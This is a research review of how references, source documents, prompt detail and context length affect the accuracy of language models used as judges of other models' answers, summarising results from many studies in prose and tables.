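An incomplete reference can lead a judge to fail correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared the verdicts of a judge given only references with human verdicts on 624 answers. The judge passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 correct ones, mostly where the reference left out an acceptable answer. These errors would understate the share of correct answers by nearly 10 points. The fire-safety judge studied by Chae and colleagues also erred towards failing answers, whereas judges without a reference mostly err towards passing them. Adding references to a benchmark may therefore lower scores too far.

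One remedy is to list more answers. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) lists other acceptable answers on a separate line and tells the judge to treat each as a full answer. Another remedy is to supply facts as well as references. On 26 answers that people had judged true but the reference-based labels had marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Longer lists do not settle how exact an answer must be. *Judging the Judges* (2024), for example, had to instruct its human graders to fail "December" where the reference was "December 20".

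The same output can score differently against two sets of references, even when both were prepared carefully. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), one annotator's output scored 91.6 against one set and 86.7 against another. The difference was largest in Hindi, at 7.6 points, and close to zero in Swedish. A gap of several points between two models on a multilingual benchmark could come from the references alone.

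### References for open-ended tasks

Many requests have no single right answer, but a good reference answer may still help a judge choose between two responses. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 judges on five datasets of human preferences, covering instructions, conversation and summaries. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

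| What the judge had | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, earlier prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, the researchers' prompt | 73.7% |
| Its own answer as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o reference, little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o reference, told to pick the more similar response | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o reference, told how to use it | 79.1% |

Putting a GPT-4o answer into the prompt added less than one point over using the judge's own answer with the same prompt. The gain was larger when the prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference, see how it met the request, and mark down material that went beyond it. These instructions split a vague comparison into several smaller ones, which may be why they help even when other good responses exist.

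Weaker judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 47.0 per cent with the earlier prompt to 69.6 with a guided reference, although the researchers' prompt alone had raised it to 61.2. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2 to 85.9, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with a reference (82.4) than with the researchers' prompt alone (83.3). A reference adds little when the judge is nearly as good as the model that wrote it. Human-edited references still improved the strongest judges on one dataset, which consists of deliberately misleading pairs.

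Judging with references also improved training. Shi and colleagues had two small models write five responses to each request and judge them, then trained the models to prefer the best response over the worst. With references written by DeepSeek V3, the trained Llama model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model picks the better of two responses, compared with 67.5 when it had judged without references. The Qwen model scored 70.0, compared with 65.1. The references helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, but the Qwen model gained less on creative tasks.

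### References the judge writes itself

When no reference exists, an evaluator can ask the judge to answer the question first and then use that answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues tested this method, which they call self-reference. In one of their examples, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. The judge calculates that 17 remain, receives that answer as the reference, and marks a tested model's answer of 11 wrong.

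If the judge had arrived at 11 itself, its answer would have become the reference, and the same procedure would have passed the wrong answer and failed a tested model that correctly answered 17. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

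Krumdick and colleagues found both effects in a single judge, GPT-4o, which chose between a right and a wrong response. Using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its own answer lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while a human reference raised it to 0.83. A judge's own answer is therefore least useful as a reference on hard questions, where the judge most needs help.

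Self-reference makes a judge's errors easier to predict. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the correlation between answering a question and grading it rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of 33 cases. The rise partly reflects grading errors moving to questions the judge cannot answer, so it is not a gain in accuracy. But it means evaluators can choose a judge simply by taking the model that answers the questions best.

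### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge with a reference could reach the right verdict by comparing the answer with the reference, or by ignoring the reference and relying on what it learned in training. Both methods lead to the same verdict when the reference is correct, so in *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones to tell the methods apart.

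The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, Natural Questions, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. SciQ covers science, and the other three cover mostly general knowledge. For a random swap, they replaced the reference with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, such as one number with another. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which they kept only if none of the study's 13 judges accepted it as true. GPT-4o then wrote one full-sentence answer to agree with each reference. This gave four pairings of reference and answer, shown here for a question about how many campuses the University of California has.

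| Reference | Answer to grade | Verdict required |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 10 | "There are 10 campuses" | Correct |
| Original: 10 | "There are 126 campuses" | Incorrect |
| Swapped: 126 | "There are 126 campuses" | Correct |
| Swapped: 126 | "There are 10 campuses" | Incorrect |

Accuracy under the swapped reference is the share of right verdicts in the last two rows:

ACCˢ = (1 / 2N) × Σ ([judge passes cˢ] + [judge fails cᵒ])

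N is the number of questions, cˢ is the answer that agrees with the swapped reference, and cᵒ is the answer that agrees with the original. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Accuracy under the original reference, ACCᵒ, is calculated the same way from the first two rows. A judge that only compared texts would have the same accuracy under both references.

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5 per cent to 49.8 per cent under random swaps of the reference answer. It was failing nearly every answer rather than guessing, and a judge that failed every answer would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o correctly failed 85.5 per cent of the answers that contradicted the false reference, but passed only 14 per cent of those that matched it.

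Three further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers used a judge's own mistaken answer as the swapped reference. It was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, probably because models have weaker beliefs about them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models still have this fault. The table shows how many points of accuracy several judges lost under random swaps. The Qwen models marked "think" were trained to reason at length before answering.

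| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

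The conclusion holds for model size, since Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than the 7B version on two datasets and better on the other two, but it does not hold for the reasoning models. GPT-5 lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points, and the "think" version of the 30B Qwen model lost far less than the ordinary version. The fault is therefore common among older and non-reasoning judges, but the strongest judge in the study was nearly free of it in 2025.

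Reasoning changed the type of error as well as the number. On SciQ, the ordinary Qwen-3-4B passed 18 per cent of the answers that matched the false reference, and the "think" version passed 93 per cent. But the "think" version also passed 76 per cent of the true answers that contradicted the reference, while the ordinary one passed 9 per cent. The "think" version was accepting answers that agreed with either the reference or the facts. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the ordinary version's because it wrongly failed fewer answers but wrongly passed more.

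Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. Instructing it to rely solely on the reference cut its loss on SciQ under random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Instructing it to reason step by step raised that loss to 66.2 but reduced the loss under plausible swaps. In one case, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

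Ordinary accuracy checks do not reveal this behaviour. Qwen-3-30B, which lost 49.3 points on SciQ, agreed with 97.1 per cent of the labels in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* with nearly the same prompt. An evaluator can test for the behaviour by swapping a few references and checking whether the verdicts change.

Judges follow false references more readily when their training has given them no competing answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges on tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to another program, with values such as a date or an account number. When the researchers changed one value in the reference to a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. Training does not teach a model which account number a particular user meant,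 so the judges had little basis for rejecting the reference.

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error, because the prompt tells the judge to follow it. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges recognised a deliberately wrong reference and still graded a correct response properly. Overriding the reference corrects a mistake when the reference is wrong, but when the reference is more recent than the judge's training, it would mark an up-to-date answer as wrong. An evaluator cannot tell these cases apart from the grade alone, so catching faulty references requires the judge to flag possible errors in the reference separately from its grade.

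## How much source material a judge needs

Many answers have to agree with a document, and a judge that never receives the document cannot tell whether they do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers in which people marked the errors. A user asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The chatbot found three passages but replied that they were not enough to work out a figure. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs, since a chatbot should decline to guess when its sources lack the answer. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. When the researchers added the passages to the prompt, the judge flagged the answer.

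A better judge model would not solve this problem. The same answer would have been right if the passages had left out the cost, and a judge that reads only the answer cannot tell whether they did.

Test results can conceal this limit, as Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge* using a simulated support desk. A program inserted faults into correct runs by an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in a series of steps. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because they gave it exactly the same text. When prompted to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs.

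### What the source adds

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measures how much seeing the source helps a judge, using seven public datasets. The datasets cover answers based on retrieved passages, translations, news summaries, instruction following, claim checking, arithmetic, and a mixed set of short answers, dialogue and summaries. Each judge graded the same items with the source ("informed") and without it ("blind"), and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

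Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, had to decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact dataset. Their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document added at least 0.188 to every judge's score, while the choice of judge changed the score without the document by at most 0.022.

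The gain was smaller for some other kinds of text. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy.

| Text to grade | Source | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (LLM-AggreFact) | Document | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| News summaries (FRANK) | Article | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Short answers (HaluEval) | Supporting facts | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Dialogue replies (HaluEval) | Supporting facts | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents (HaluEval) | Document | 0.689 | 0.700 |

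The last two gains are within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the long documents contained more text than the judge could use. In translations from English into German and Russian, giving the judge the English sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 points. Across 49 types of error, the source generally helped most when the evidence for the error lay outside the answer, unlike a grammatical mistake, which is visible without the source.

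Giving the judge the source article reduced its false complaints about the news summaries. Without the article, the judge flagged 93 per cent of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. With it, the judge flagged only 31 per cent of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the errors (84 per cent). By contrast, judges that mark exam answers without a reference tend to pass too many wrong answers. The difference probably arises because this prompt asked the judge to look for defects, and the researchers counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three runs.

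False complaints do more damage when a system acts on them. In another test, two models revised 1,080 of their own responses after reading a judge's complaints, and a program checked whether the responses met requirements such as length and format. The original responses met 84 per cent of the requirements. After feedback from a blind judge, the figure fell to 70 per cent, because the models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements they had already met. Telling the models to revise without giving them feedback raised the figure from 84 to 87 per cent, and feedback from an informed judge raised it to 88.

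This blind judge had not read the user's request, which would be unusual in practice. But a judge that read the request with its requirements removed did nearly as much harm. On question answering, feedback from the blind judge did about as much harm as an instruction to revise with no feedback.

Three researchers at a company called Hosho ran the study. They wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Of those, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical threshold they had set. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they wrote them. The results supported the predicted gap between blind and informed judges. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, failed.

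### Irrelevant, partial and wrong sources

An evaluator might give the judge every available document to be safe. To test how this affects the judge, the researchers gave Gemini the right source mixed in with irrelevant documents. The share of marked errors it found fell from 92.3 per cent with the source alone to 90.3 per cent with two extra documents and 87.3 per cent with ten. This loss of 2 to 5 points is small compared with the gain from having the source at all.

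Giving the judge the wrong document was worse. The researchers replaced the source with one of the same length from a different item with the same kind of task.

| Source in the prompt | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The wrong document contained no evidence about the answer, yet the judge found more of the errors with it than with no source. The judge flagged errors more often, and some of the extra flags happened to match real errors. An evaluator who measured only the share of errors found would count the wrong document as an improvement, much as Mohammadi's blind judge appeared to detect faults it could not see. If a retrieval program picks the judge's documents, its mistakes can make the judge perform worse than it would with no documents.

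The judge can also manage with much less than the full source. For 166 answers, the researchers selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11 per cent of the text. With only these sentences, the judge found 90.8 per cent of the errors, compared with 92.7 per cent with the full source, so it kept 98 per cent of its recall. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and for that reason the test missed the bar set in advance. (The counts are lower than in the table because this prompt also defined what the answer had to do.)

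The 98 per cent figure overstates how good the selection is. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest of the source, the judge still found 87.0 per cent of the errors, or 94 per cent of what it found with the full source. The larger change was that false complaints nearly tripled. The relevant sentences seem to matter mainly because they let the judge confirm that correct claims have support.

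The share of errors found also depends on the counting method. A small language model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, a larger RAGTruth sample showed no gain from the source, with 95 per cent of errors found without it and 92 per cent with it. The false-complaint counts don't require this matching, because any complaint about an error-free answer is false, but they come from only 33 to 100 such answers.

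The format of the source made a modest difference. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The share of errors found also fell, by half a percentage point.

Background information helps most when the judge does not already have it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether text explaining the user's request helps judges decide if prompts and replies are safe. The explanation consistently helped on a set of novel prompts but had no significant effect on a set of multilingual ones.

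### A reference summary beside the article

Many evaluators already have a reference answer that they could give the judge along with the source. On the news summaries, adding the reference undid most of the benefit of providing the article. The table shows how Gemini graded the same sentences with different material. Precision is the share of its reported errors that were real.

| Material in the prompt | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
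|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Summary and reference | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Summary and article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Summary, article and reference | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82 per cent. The reference summaries were correct, but each was only one of many acceptable summaries of its article. If an article reports both the cause of a fire and the number of people injured, and the reference mentions only the cause, a judge that relies on the reference will flag a true sentence about the injuries as unsupported. The researchers suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

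The reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. Gemini's balanced accuracy on the HaluEval short answers was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the supporting facts and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the facts raised accuracy by 0.051. An answer that differs from the reference on such a question is normally wrong, whereas a summary that differs from its reference may just include other facts. Part of the gain is automatic, since a correct answer here repeats the reference. But the judge also caught more of the wrong answers with the reference (88 per cent) than with the facts (85 per cent).

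Each result comes from one judge and one dataset, although three runs gave nearly the same figures. The results are compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that references help judges choose between two open-ended responses. Gemini instead had to decide whether each sentence was wrong, and omissions from the reference do more harm in that task.

Even seeing the question can make a judge without the source less accurate. When the question was removed, the blind judge's balanced accuracy on the short answers rose from 0.645 to 0.790, and the share of correct answers it flagged fell from 54 to 20 per cent. The question may have prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain part of the change.

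### Choosing between answers based on a document

When two answers draw on the same document, one may be more complete while the other is more accurate, so a judge needs to know which quality comes first. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, set an order of criteria for ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers:

1. Refusal: whether the answer declines when the document lacks the information, and only then.
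2. Faithfulness: whether the document supports everything in the answer.
3. Completeness: whether the answer covers the essential information.
4. Conciseness: whether it leaves out what nobody asked for.

The judge moves to the next criterion only if the two answers tie on the earlier ones. In one pair, both answers are correct about who had the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft. The second also contains a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the document does not support, so the first should win on faithfulness.

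Xu and colleagues tested 20 models and counted a judgement as correct only if the model chose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with an average of 55.3 per cent, but its results varied widely between criteria.

| Criterion | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answer in the document | 96.0% | Not tested |
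| Refusal, answer not in the document | 48.4% | Not tested |
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

With the document in its prompt, o1 was good at picking the more faithful answer to a question. It did worse than chance at picking the more concise answer, which Xu and colleagues link to judges' general preference for longer answers. It often preferred an invented answer to a justified refusal. Telling judges which single criterion applied to a pair helped only a little, so the difficulty was not just in following the order of the criteria.

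The judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. The researchers had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and discard correct verdicts based on the wrong criterion, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Accuracy fell most for completeness and conciseness.

These scores describe models from early 2025. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark, but for open-weight models and reward models, which developers train to score answers. It also counts each choice separately, so chance is 50 per cent and its figures can't be compared with o1's. Most of these models did only slightly better than chance. Many preferred the shorter answer, unlike the 2025 judges, so they did well on conciseness and badly on completeness. Like o1, they often preferred an attempted answer to a justified refusal.

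### Loss of accuracy from length

A long document can reduce accuracy even if the model finds the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this with models solving problems, not judging answers. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. As a separate check, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word.

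With prompts of 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Llama 3.1 8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy in answering the questions still fell by 24.2 per cent. Adding blank spaces could also lower accuracy, although the effect varied widely. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems and 1 point on exam questions. Gemini gained 6 points on the arithmetic and lost 4 on the exam questions, while Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on the arithmetic and 68 on the exam questions.

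A judge that grades against a source also has to find a passage and then reason from it, so these results suggest that it can quote the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. They do not show how much accuracy a judge would lose, because the models tested are old and checking a claim can be easier than solving a problem.

The remedy may not carry over to judges either. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from a new, shorter prompt, which improved its results by up to 4 per cent on a long-context benchmark. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had a judge restate the document before grading long summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. The shorter prompt may explain the difference.

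*LongRM* (2025) reports that judges, too, became less accurate as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. At that length, Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on one type of task. Random choices would sometimes be right, so the zero probably means that the model stopped returning usable verdicts. The paper lists badly formatted verdicts among the common failures.

Newer judges do better, but length still affects their accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested recent models on LongRewardBench, a set of 243 items with long contexts. GPT-5.6 scored 82.7 per cent with reasoning and 81.3 without, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 73.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8. On JudgeBench, where the texts are short, Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6, with 94.7 per cent against 93.1. A judge's accuracy on short texts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones.

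Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing text. The table shows how accurate four of them were at each context length.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 76.3% | 71.2% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| DReX-Max | 79.7% | 66.1% | 56.2% | 61.0% |

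All four models lost accuracy beyond 4,000 tokens, and the smallest, Kev-4B, lost the most. Each column covers only 41 to 59 items, so the sampling error is more than 10 points. The longer items may also have been harder for reasons other than length. But on the benchmarks of shorter texts, Jev, pplx-decider and DReX-Max were statistically level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and here they trailed it by 10 to 12 points.

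The length of the answer being graded can matter more than the length of the source. Xu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of six strong judges on ContextualJudgeBench. From the shortest documents to the longest, accuracy rose from 57 to 64 per cent for the shortest answers but fell from 58 to 21 per cent for the longest answers. Length does not explain all of this fall, because the longest answers come disproportionately from the conciseness pairs, on which judges did badly anyway. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found no general rule about answer length across six datasets, and on one of them some judges were more accurate on longer answers.

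### Long records of an agent's work

When an agent operates a computer, the source material is a record of everything it did, which can run to hundreds of screenshots. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can find a decisive detail in such a record. They had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. They then swapped the two recordings, so that each instruction was paired with a recording of someone competently completing the other task. In one 115-step recording, the person drew a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asked for, then coloured and exported the design as requested.

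The benchmark has 1,373 items with a median of 121 steps. The researchers tested eleven models as judges, most of them in two ways. In the first, they put the whole record, up to 300 screenshots, in the prompt. In the second, the judge used software tools to open the parts of the record it chose. The table shows balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items.

| Judge | Whole record | Inspection with tools |
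|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points when it chose what to read, giving it the best result of any judge, but Qwen lost 7. Given the whole record, Qwen accepted 94 per cent of the successful recordings and rejected 62 per cent of the mismatched ones. When it used tools to choose what to read, those rates were 75 and 65 per cent, so it rejected many more successful recordings and caught few extra mismatches. Selective reading helps only if the judge selects well, and the open-weight models in this study mostly did not.

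The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers combined screenshots into larger images for some of the whole-record tests and used different tool software for different judges. They also chose the hardest items by selecting those on which three other models often failed. On the easier items, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 96.0 per cent with the whole record.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a judge that labels the progress made at every step of a run. After trying many designs, its researchers chose to put the entire run into one request, which suits a task where every step needs a label. For a single verdict on a long run, the *AgentHorizon* results give no general reason to prefer either method, so an evaluator would need to try both with the chosen judge on runs that people have already labelled.

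## Detailed instructions, rubrics and examples

A grading prompt can be one sentence or several pages of definitions, rules and worked examples. An evaluator writes these instructions once and reuses them for every item, so adding detail takes little extra work. The evidence on whether it improves the grades is mixed. Extra detail tends to help when it gives the judge a standard it would not have applied by itself, but it often has little effect, or does some harm, when the judge would have applied that standard anyway.

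### The claim that long prompts confuse judges

The claim that long prompts make judges less accurate goes back to *Judging the Judges*, which has an appendix headed "Too much info confuses judges". Nine models answered 400 questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts on those answers with people's. Each judge received a list of reference answers and had to reply with one word. Human graders agreed with the human majority 98.5 per cent of the time, so most disagreements between a judge and people were the judge's mistakes.

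The researchers tried four prompts. The two shortest (about 45 and 58 tokens) asked only for an evaluation against the references. The third (245 tokens) added guidelines on what counts as a match, and the fourth (301 tokens) gave rules with examples. As the prompts grew longer, the three best judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) agreed slightly more with people, while the other judges agreed less. The researchers suggest that weaker models cannot follow many instructions at once. Most of the smaller judges were also more likely to change their verdicts when the references were reordered, which fits that explanation.

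But the prompts differed in more than length. The 245-token prompt describes the task as evaluating an answer as "True" or "False", then requires the word "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token prompt also requires one of those two words, then allows "maybe correct" if the judge is unsure. Weak judges may have done worse because of these contradictions rather than the length. Even the longest of these prompts is far shorter than the SimpleQA Verified prompt.

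One more rule might also have helped in this study. The human graders were told to fail incomplete answers, but the main experiment's prompt template left that rule out. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 per cent of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34 per cent of the incomplete ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for Edward VI. It may have passed some of the incomplete answers because it was applying a looser standard than the human graders had been given.

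### Two numbers that describe a judge's errors

*Judging the Judges* also describes each judge with two probabilities. The judge applies the grading criteria properly with probability P_c. The rest of the time it guesses, and passes the answer with probability P₊ whether the answer is right or wrong. This gives two pass rates:

Right answers passed = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

Wrong answers passed = (1 − P_c) × P₊

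P_c is the pass rate for correct answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, so an evaluator with human labels can calculate it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Dividing the pass rate for wrong answers by 1 − P_c gives P₊. For GPT-4 Turbo, P_c was 0.87 and P₊ was 0.69, which means it guessed on 13 per cent of answers and passed 69 per cent of those, or 9 per cent of all answers.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
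|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | Nearly 100% | 34% |

The paper calls P₊ "leniency bias", but leniency can also mean the share of errors that are false passes. Unlike P₊, that share depends on how many of the graded answers are wrong. People accepted about 70 per cent of the answers in this study, so GPT-4 Turbo had more than twice as many chances to fail a right answer as to pass a wrong one. At the rates in the table, it would make about as many false passes as false fails. Its scores for the nine tested models were on average about one point lower than the human scores, even though its P₊ was well above one half.

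The model is a simplification, because a judge that misapplies the criteria is still more likely to pass an incomplete answer than an absurd one. But the high value for Llama 2 70B fits another test in the study. When the researchers replaced every answer with "Yes" or "Sure", that judge marked a significant number of them correct.

### How a long prompt made judges stricter

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) repeated the test of prompt length with current models and much harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and ten models judged its answers against the references. Each judge used three prompts: a minimal one, a middle one with more instructions and four examples, and a long one with grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Judges used each prompt at two levels of reasoning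 effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort produced 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

The counts of false passes and false fails below follow from the paper's error counts and leniency rates. "Nearly agreed" items are the 124 on which at least 90 per cent of the combinations, but not all, gave the same verdict. "Ambiguous" items are the 47 with less agreement.

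| | Shortest prompt | Middle prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Errors | 406 | 386 | 475 |
| False passes | 330 | 283 | 249 |
| False fails | 76 | 103 | 226 |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 73.3% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy on nearly agreed items | 98.1% | 97.7% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous items | 61.8% | 65.0% | 66.3% |

Accuracy was almost the same with the longest prompt as with the shortest, but the judges made 81 fewer false passes and 150 more false fails. Most of the drop in false passes came from the ambiguous items, where they fell from 297 to 229 and accuracy rose by 4.5 points. On the nearly agreed items, accuracy fell by 4.5 points as false fails rose from 14 to 139, which was most of the overall increase.

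The shortest prompt would overstate Gemini's score by about 2.1 points. The longest would overstate it by only 0.2 points because false passes and false fails nearly cancel, although more of the individual verdicts are wrong. An evaluator who wants one overall score might therefore prefer the longest prompt, while one who acts on each verdict might prefer a shorter one.

The judges may have become stricter because of the long prompt's rules rather than its length. Under one rule, a single critical error makes the whole response false "even if the final answer looks plausible". The judge also has to check that the reasoning is sound after comparing the final answer with the reference. A response that reaches the right number through a faulty step should therefore fail under this prompt, while a judge that only compares final answers would pass it. Some of the added false fails may have occurred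 because judges followed the prompt.

The way the researchers labelled the answers makes this hard to settle. They used the judges' majority verdict as the ground truth for 553 of the 600 items, and labelled only the other 47, which were ambiguous, by hand. Only a third of the combinations used the long prompt, so a judge that correctly rejected a response for faulty reasoning could be outvoted and counted as wrong. On the 429 items where all 60 combinations agreed, every judge scored 100 per cent by definition, even if all of them were wrong. The overall accuracy of 96.5 per cent is therefore probably too high. On the 47 items with independent labels, accuracy was 64.4 per cent, though these are the items on which judges disagreed most.

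### Choice of model and reasoning effort

The extra errors under the long prompt came from a few models. The table combines both levels of reasoning effort, and its accuracy and leniency figures cover all three prompts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Leniency | Errors, shortest prompt | Errors, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 43.2% | 25 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 77.2% | 35 | 29 |
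| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 62.9% | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69.4% | 38 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 86.8% | 48 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 44.2% | 23 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 78.9% | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 58.6% | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | 31 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | 76 | 63 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra together made 100 more errors with the longest prompt than with the shortest, while the other eight judges together made 31 fewer. The explanation from 2024 that weak judges lose track of long instructions does not fit these two, because neither is a weak model and DeepSeek made the fewest errors of all the judges with the shortest prompt. They may have applied the rule about faulty reasoning more strictly than the others.

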